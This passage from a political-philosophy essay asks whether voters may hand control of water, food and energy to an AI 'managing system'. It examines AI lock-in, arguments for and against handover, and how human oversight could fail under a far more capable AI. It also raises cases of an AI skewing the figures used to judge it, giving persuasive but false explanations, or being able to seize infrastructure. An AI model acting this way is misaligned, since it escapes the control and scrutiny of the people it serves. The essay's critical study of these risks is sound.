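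Rawls derived the principle from an agreement among people who do not know which generation they belong to. These people know that they are all contemporaries, so they have nothing to gain by agreeing to save, because their ancestors have already saved or failed to. Rawls first solved this problem by assuming that they cared about their descendants. He later had them choose the principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, which does not depend on family feeling.

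Suppose an aquifer holds 1,000 units of water, rain adds 10 a year, and the managing system pumps out 30 a year. The aquifer will be empty in 50 years. Rawls's principle might allow this pumping if the system used the extra harvests to pay for desalination plants that could supply as much water afterwards. It would not allow the system to spend all the gains on cheaper food. Madison's test of debts against benefits leads to much the same answer.

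Both tests assume that one kind of wealth can replace another. This is plausible for water, but less so for a species or a sacred river. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* finds that the American founders generally believed the earth belonged in some sense to humankind as a whole. If that is right, a generation that drains an aquifer is using up something that was never entirely its own, even if it leaves fair compensation.

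A just savings rule written into the managing system would answer many complaints about depletion, and it would help Version A in a way that votes every ten years cannot. It would not give the system a right to rule. The agreement behind the rule is hypothetical, so we can use it to work out what future people should fairly inherit, but not to show that they have accepted the system as manager of that inheritance.

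### Institutions that do not wear out

Old laws are easier to tolerate because their application can change even when nobody amends them, as officials retire and their successors read the same words differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could stop this. They concluded that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

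Their argument begins with copying. A computer stores an AI's goals as digital information, which error correction can keep almost perfectly intact. For example, suppose an institution keeps three copies, and each digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in each copy each year. If a yearly check restores whatever most of the copies contain, an error survives only when at least two copies fail at the same digit. For a given digit, the chance of this is about three in a million each year. With five copies, the chance of an error surviving falls to about one in a hundred million.

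When the stored goals don't clearly answer a new question, the institution can restart an early copy of the AI and consult it. The institution can also fill every post with AIs that it has checked against the originals, so no new official brings new values. If it also has overwhelming economic and military power, outsiders can't overthrow it. Finnveden and his co-authors described this as feasible but did not predict that anyone would do it.

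An AI's values probably wouldn't always be separate enough from the rest of its mind to preserve in this way. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences often change them. An AI with a similar mind might have to stop learning to keep the same values, which would make it a poor manager of a changing world. Consulting an early copy has limits too, because its answer may depend on how somebody explains three centuries of history to it.

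*Cold Takes' Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the very long future, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI-run institutions are one of several developments that could make choices this century matter for a very long time.

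A system that kept its original goals for only two centuries would outlast everyone who had voted for it, so the test case doesn't depend on trillions of years. Version B would have much of the power that Finnveden and his co-authors assume, since it would control the world's energy and computing. Version A is less exposed because its scope is limited, but a scheduled vote offers little protection if the institutions that hold it collapse. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a small but serious risk that AGI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions.

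The same technology could also preserve good rules. An AI that could enforce an 80 percent threshold for a thousand years could also enforce a vote every ten years for just as long, and refuse any temporary majority's request to cancel the next vote. Whether a lasting rule is good for future people depends on whether it leaves other decisions open to them.

### Speaking for people who cannot vote

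Periodic votes are the simplest remedy, and some places already use them for constitutions. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required the state to ask voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise it, which is close to Jefferson's interval. Voters refused by a large majority in 2017, and the existing constitution stayed in force, which avoided the gap in government that Madison feared. An expiry date gives future people stronger protection, because the system ends unless they choose to keep it. But if the system distributes food, letting it lapse could be deadly. The designers would need to keep other ways of distributing food ready, or let the system wind down over several years.

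Neither remedy helps people who will be born after the water has gone. Wales and Israel have tried giving future people an advocate, but such an advocate depends on the goodwill of people alive now and may lose it by being effective. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what those bodies do and make recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly, but they can decline to follow a recommendation if they have good reason. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 with more power to delay legislation. It appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

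In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take future people's needs and interests into account. The promise is not legally binding and gives future people no vote or veto. Its main use will probably be to let campaigners quote it to governments that ignore it.

Living people can also try to imagine themselves in the future. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba had some groups of residents discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060, and these groups were more willing than the others to take on difficult long-term problems. An AI could do something similar on a larger scale. It could speak in a planning meeting as a farmer of 2100, for example, and object to a proposal to drain her river.

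Such a proxy could usefully point out facts that living people would rather ignore. People in 2100 will almost certainly need water, and an AI might estimate how much each plan would leave them. It is much less likely to know how they would weigh food against independence, partly because growing up under the managing system would shape their opinions. Giving the proxies votes would make this ignorance dangerous. If each of the 9.3 billion people expected to be born by 2100 had a proxy vote, the proxies could outvote every living adult, and whoever trained the AI would decide how those votes were cast.

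## Whether people may vote to be governed by a machine

Even if the world ballot had been as free and well informed as possible, and the managing system respected everyone's rights, the voters would still have put a machine in charge of people. Some writers think this would be wrong however good the machine was. Others think a good enough machine would rule better than any human, and that people should want a handover, the deliberate transfer of political decisions from people to AI systems.

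### The case for handover

In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", the writer Scott Alexander treats the state as a service provider that people may automate like any other. Software already times traffic lights and calculates tax bills, and few people want clerks to take over again. If an AI could also run the courts and reservoirs better than officials do, on this view it is hard to see what people would lose by letting it.

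Alexander describes several forms a handover could take. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the one called "God". If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they would want it to have, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Even Version B is more modest, since it covers only resources.

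The argument deserves to be taken seriously because human rulers have often been terrible. In 1959 and 1960, China's government exported grain while a famine was killing millions of its people. An AI that reliably prevented famines would do more for its subjects than many governments have. They might not lose much power either, since someone with one vote among a hundred million has little to begin with.

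But governing differs from most services. A laundry's customers know what they want and can switch to another laundry. When two districts want the same river, however, somebody has to decide which of them gets it and make the other comply. Traffic lights also make some drivers wait so that others can go, but those drivers lose only a little time, while people in the district that loses the river could lose their farms.

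An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for handing control to AIs that reflect philosophically, because they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. The author considers the worry that this would disenfranchise people, and replies that continuing without a handover would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. This reply has some force if the alternative is that a few people or companies decide everything, but it is less persuasive if people could keep their votes and give other beings a say too.

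The AI Futures Project recommends a much fuller scheme in *AI 2040*, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that the extra decade is meant to give people time to solve alignment, share out AI's benefits and keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. In the scenario, average wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a payment called the Citizen's Dividend. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and in 2040 they hand over to them.

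This plan sensibly has people gather evidence before they hand anything over. However, two years is very little time for the last steps. Specialists might manage to examine the new science of alignment by 2040, but most of the world's adults would have to trust their conclusions.

### Raz's service conception

The best philosophical support for handing decisions to an AI system comes from Raz's service conception, on which a directive binds someone if following it helps her act on reasons she already has. Suppose a farmer, who has reason not to drain her well, must decide each week whether to pump. On her own she is right in 60 weeks out of 100, while the managing system is right in 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 42 of those weeks, and the system will be right in 36 of the 42. If she obeys only when she agrees, she will still be right in 60 weeks, rather than the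 90 she would get by always obeying.

Raz concluded that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own judgment on the matter. The person may still think the system is wrong, but she shouldn't act on that belief.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. The system might have authority over this farmer but not over her neighbour, a retired hydrologist who manages his own well better than the system would. It might also have authority over how much water she pumps but not over what she plants. Version B would give the system the same authority over everyone, across all major resources. Even if the system were excellent, Raz's thesis would probably justify only part of that authority.

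In a 2006 essay, Raz added that the matter must be one where it is better to get things right than to decide for oneself. A computer might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people would say she has reason to choose for herself and risk a mistake. How much water to release from a dam on a given night is clearly a matter to get right. Whether a valley should stay farmland or become a reservoir seems different, because the people who live there would be deciding what sort of life to lead.

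People arguably don't decide for themselves in a democracy either, since a farmer outvoted by 4.7 billion people has hardly chosen her own future. This is a fair objection to applying Raz's condition to electorates rather than individuals. It is weaker when the people of one valley vote on how their own valley is run, because each of them has a noticeable share in the decision. And when children are starving, managing the food supply well matters more than anyone's wish to control it.

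Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks the service conception is AI's most promising route to legitimacy. People don't need to understand the system's reasoning if they can check its track record, but they need something to compare that record with. Suppose harvests rise by 10 percent in districts the system manages and by 8 percent in similar districts that opted out. The system has added perhaps 2 percentage points. If no district had opted out, the system's supporters could credit it with all 10. Rost adds that an AI vastly more capable than humans could influence the figures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those figures measure what people care about.

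### Expertise does not make anyone the boss

Estlund calls the belief that knowing best gives someone the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One of his reasons is that any group of experts may share a bias that outsiders suspect but cannot prove. Even if educated voters make better decisions on average, for example, their education may come with class interests that partly cancel the advantage. An AI's training could likewise leave it with a bias that no test has found.

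Alexander's proposal is meant to avoid this problem by applying only once people have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. But the 1.2 billion dissenters may not be satisfied. If they still have doubts after seeing the same tests as everyone else, somebody must explain why other people's confidence should settle the matter for them.

A defender of the managing system can also say that its authority comes from the voters who appointed it, not from its expertise. This answers Estlund's objection, but the system's authority then depends on whether voters may make such an appointment. Its skill becomes a reason for choosing it, as a surgeon's skill is a reason for choosing her.

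People often try to use a machine's expertise without giving it authority by making it an adviser. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court required warnings about the score's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost uses the case to show that even accurate predictions would not have given the program a right to decide who goes to prison.

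This compromise becomes harder to maintain as the adviser improves. If an official judged no better than the farmer with the well and overruled the system whenever she disagreed with it, she would be wrong six times out of seven when she did so. After a few public failures, she would probably stop overruling it. The machine would still legally be an adviser, but in practice it would be making the decisions.

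### Dependence on a power nobody can check

Republican philosophers such as Pettit would object even if the AI never made a mistake, because it could still interfere with people at will. On their view, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A benevolent AI that controlled the world's water without being answerable to anyone would therefore dominate people even if it gave them everything they needed.

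If a company or government can change the AI's goals, people depend on its goodwill. If nobody can change them, people need to be certain that the AI's makers got the goals right, and they would have no remedy for a mistake. Both possibilities are problems for a defender, who might reply that an AI which cannot act badly dominates people no more than gravity does.

Human institutions manage similar risks by having several checks. A secretive central bank may still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its governor if the answers are poor. If three independent checks each miss an abuse one time in ten, all three will miss the same abuse only one time in a thousand. Rost argues that the checks would stop being independent under an AI far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI is doing. In the extreme case, all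 three would miss the same abuses and so catch no more than a single check would.

Rost tests a limited form of AI rule that resembles Version A. The AI has a bounded mandate, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and people must periodically renew its authority. Rost still finds structural failures on four of six standards. Better institutions might fix two of these by preventing the AI's scope from growing and keeping the rest of government working if the AI broke down. The other two failures are that people could not understand the AI's reasons and would permanently depend on it. Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

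Much depends on how far the system surpasses human ability. Ordinary auditors might have little trouble checking a system that allocated water only somewhat better than a good water board. Voters would then have a reason to prefer a less capable system, even if it meant somewhat less grain.

### Decisions people cannot follow

In a 2016 essay, the philosopher John Danaher called rule by algorithms "algocracy" and extended Estlund's problem with rule by experts to it. If algorithms make better decisions than people, people face pressure to let them decide, and gradually lose both their part in public decisions and their understanding of those decisions. Danaher thought legitimate government needs both. He considered remedies including human review, improving people's abilities, and giving each person an AI to help her keep up, but doubted that any would fully work.

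Lazar's paper on duties of explanation also argues that people who govern with computers owe explanations to the whole community, because its members must be able to tell whether those people are using their power properly. Telling one farmer that the system cut her ration because her soil scored badly does not meet this duty. She and thousands of others might each accept such an explanation without discovering that the scoring method had penalised every farm in their region.

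Human government is not very transparent either. Juries in many countries give no reasons, and ministers often give reasons that are not their real ones. An AI could explain its decisions to everyone in their own language and answer questions at any hour, but what matters is whether the explanations accurately describe how it reached those decisions. A persuasive system could produce a satisfying account of almost any allocation.

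Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could inspect in full and still not follow. Research may solve the first problem. Voters could deal with the second by requiring the system to use only methods that competent people can follow. Many people might accept this requirement even if it reduced the harvest from 110 tonnes to 105, just as the players in DeepMind's shared-pool game preferred a simple rule they understood to an AI that earned them more.

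The political theorist Arthur Applbaum sets a different standard in *Legitimacy* (2019). He holds that a government rules legitimately only if it is a free group agent made up of free citizens, so that when it acts, they are acting together. It must secure their basic rights, give them an equal say in choosing who governs, and act on decisions that reflect reasons. An AI might do better than most parliaments at securing rights and acting on reasons, but giving citizens an equal say is harder. Under Version A, the world's people might be said to act through the system, as a shipowner acts through a captain she can dismiss. Under Version B, they would act together once, and afterwards the system would mostly act without them.

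In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought people with no part in public affairs would stop thinking about them, and that their minds and morals would suffer. He may have exaggerated, since many citizens of democracies take little interest in politics and still lead full lives. But they live among others who do take an interest, and they can start to when something goes wrong.

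### Whether opponents have a better plan

The debate in late 2026 was partly about whether these objections matter, since many people expect a handover whatever anyone thinks of it. In an October lecture, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He despises this consensus, and thinks people accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of the lecture, published as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

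Ball's main evidence is that people have overestimated how fast AI displaces humans. Someone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago, and was told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is useful evidence against confident predictions of when displacement will happen, but it may still be happening slowly. Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

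An inevitable handover could still be illegitimate, just as a coup that is certain to succeed can still be wrong. Teslo describes a man at a large AI lab who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support handover. Even if everyone in AI safety supported it, they could not consent on behalf of anyone else.

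The world ballot partly meets Teslo's objection, because everyone gets a vote, but it doesn't meet the objection of a person who refuses. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes "I do not consent" to letting a machine write humanity's story. He thinks every person and group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so no single power could be aligned with all of them, and a permanent peace would require some of them to lose permanently. His argument is strongest against permanent rule. One could reply that every government leaves some people unsatisfied, but people who lose under an ordinary government can hope to win later.

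In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that handover is a bad solution but thinks its critics have nothing better. He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for instance, proposes that people use AI to monitor other AIs and keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead to contain the rest. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

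Competition could make human control unstable. If one shipping company lets an AI change its routes within seconds while a rival waits for a manager to approve each change, the rival will lose customers until it stops waiting. Armies and governments face similar pressure. A country that decides to keep humans in charge could find a few years later that it has to give up that control to keep up with its rivals.

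This argument is much weaker in the test case. A world that could hold a binding ballot of 5.9 billion adults, and then enforce one allocation of water and energy on everybody, could presumably also enforce a limit on how much anyone hands over to AI. A defender may say that only the managing system would be strong enough to enforce that limit. In that case people could give it that job alone, which would give it far less power than control of the world's food.

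### Voting away the vote

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that if a person may sell himself into slavery, a whole people may likewise submit to a ruler. Mill rejected the premise in *On Liberty*. He argued that society lets people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom, and that this is no reason to enforce the sale, because someone who sells himself gives up all later use of that freedom.

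The equality argument for majority rule has the same difficulty, since it gives little support to a vote that ends everyone's equal say. The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view when he asked what a democracy should do if the majority votes for a tyrant. He thought people should value democracy chiefly as a way to dismiss governments without bloodshed, so its supporters can consistently refuse to honour a vote that removes this power.

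Neither argument is conclusive. People may bind themselves for life in other ways, for instance by having children. Nozick thought a free society would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. If everyone loses the vote together and no person controls the machine, nobody ranks below anyone else, so a vote for AI rule may preserve a kind of equality while giving up self-government. Unlike slavery, Version B also leaves people free to worship, marry and argue as they like.

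A larger problem with the comparison to slavery is that it understates the case against the managing system. A man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, but people who vote for Version B also give up the dissenters' freedom. Nozick accepts voluntary slavery but immediately adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." So one can reject Mill's view of the slave contract and still deny that a majority may sign one for the dissenters. Rousseau objected to Grotius on similar grounds, saying that even a man who could give himself away could not give away his children.

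Dissenters lose something in every vote, so their loss alone does not rule out Version B. But unlike an ordinary vote, this kind of vote takes away most of their means of reversing the result.

Even if a people has no right to abolish its own democracy, stopping it from doing so may cause more harm. In January 1992, Algeria's army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, partly because the party's opponents feared there would never be another. The civil war that followed killed at least tens of thousands of people, and Algerians got neither the government they were about to elect nor a secure democracy. Someone who thinks the world has no right to vote for Version B should therefore be slow to conclude that an army may cancel the ballot.

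Newfoundland, a dominion close to bankruptcy, gave up self-government peacefully. Its legislature voted in 1933 to suspend itself without asking the voters first. From February 1934, a governor and six appointed commissioners ran the country. Britain had promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself and its people asked for it. The treasury was in surplus by the early 1940s, but Britain waited until the war was over. In 1948 Newfoundlanders voted on their future, and 52.3 percent chose to join Canada.

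The commission improved health care and other services, and people got their choice back. But they had to wait fourteen years and depend on a government in London to keep its word. That government was answerable to voters and to other governments. Under Version B, the equivalent promise would have to come from the power that people wanted to remove.

### Delegation and surrender

People routinely hand over decisions without giving up self-government. They delegate a power when they can take it back, it has limits, and those affected can challenge its use. They surrender it when none of these conditions holds in practice, even if all of them hold on paper. Most real cases fall between the two. Mill also accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom without giving it up.

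*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust. People hand off decisions when an AI acts on its own, and they hand off trust when it could betray them and they rely on it not to. Either can happen without the other. An AI might schedule irrigation by itself on a network whose valves the staff can shut at any time. Another might ask permission for every release of water but be able to seize all the dams. The second looks more obedient, but accepting it is closer to surrendering control, because people could remove it only if it agreed.

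Ancient Rome used the office of dictator for both temporary power and power for life. In an emergency, Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months to protect the existing constitution. Rost recalls the traditional story of Cincinnatus, who won his war and resigned after sixteen days. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and the republic did not survive.

#### Central banks

Independent central banks are the usual example of democratic delegation to experts. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and a nine-member committee votes on the interest rate needed to reach it. The committee publishes its votes, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. When inflation passed 11 percent in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. Parliament can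 revoke the Bank's independence at any time by an ordinary majority.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that unelected bodies need clear goals and that politicians should keep the big choices about who gets what. Deciding how much water each region receives is mostly a choice of that kind, so even Version A delegates something that Tucker would withhold from a central banker. The distinction is not sharp, because interest rates also help some people at others' expense.

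Voters could reduce the problem by making the main distributive choices themselves. They could rule, for example, that household water comes first and that no district's supply may fall by more than 10 percent in a year. The system would calculate daily water releases within those limits.

#### Versions A and B

Version A meets much of the standard for delegation because of its limited scope, its opt-outs and its repeal rule. Its main weakness is the long wait for a vote. If the system wrongly cut off a district in its second year, the next scheduled vote would be eight years away. The district would need a court that could hear its case and an official who could suspend the order that week. Without these, the district could not properly challenge the decision, even though voters could later recall the system.

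People must also remain able to make the decisions themselves. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might one day hand decisions back, so people should not dismantle the institutions that used to make them. A commenter replies that keeping the institutions is not enough, because officials who only review an AI's proposals will gradually lose the skill to make their own. Their reviews may still sound competent long after that. Keeping people in practice will also seem more wasteful as the AI performs better.

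Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. A water authority could guard against a similar loss of skill by having its engineers run one region by hand for part of every year.

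Version B is much closer to surrender. A simple majority cannot recall the system even if they agree it has failed, and it controls the food and energy they would need to resist it. It is not quite a slave contract, because 80 percent of voters could still formally end it, but in practice that would depend on whether the system complied.

A defender of Version B could compare it to the European Central Bank, but Version B lacks most of the bank's safeguards. The bank is even harder to undo, because all 27 member states must agree to change the treaty that sets out its powers, and people rarely accuse Europeans of having surrendered. Some critics of the bank do make roughly that accusation, and they have a point about the repeal rule. But the bank controls money and not wheat, its president serves a single eight-year term, courts hear challenges to its decisions, and a country can leave the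 European Union.

### Who writes the machine's rules

People who delegate a task normally say what they want done. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri applies this idea to the written principles that companies use to train AI. In Anthropic's method, called constitutional AI, a document describes how the model should behave, and the model learns to judge its own answers by it. Abiri thinks publishing such principles is an improvement, but that a company's document cannot have the authority of one the public wrote. The essay proposes that ordinary citizens deliberate on the principles and that special courts decide hard cases, with developers using the rulings as further training material.

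In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a small trial in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model that Anthropic trained on it showed less bias on a standard test and performed about as well at other tasks. Anyone could ignore the chatbot, so the trial does not show that people could agree on rules for dividing a river's water.

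Public authorship would make the managing system's goals less dependent on its makers and give courts and auditors a standard to hold it to, but it is only one condition of delegation. A rule that the system must meet "basic needs" before anything else leaves many questions open, such as whether a herder's needs include her herd. If the system answers such questions and nobody can overrule it, it will soon be writing most of the constitution itself. Abiri's courts would help, provided their rulings changed what the system did. Checking that would require engineers who did not work for the system's makers and who could enter the control room without relying on the system to let them in.
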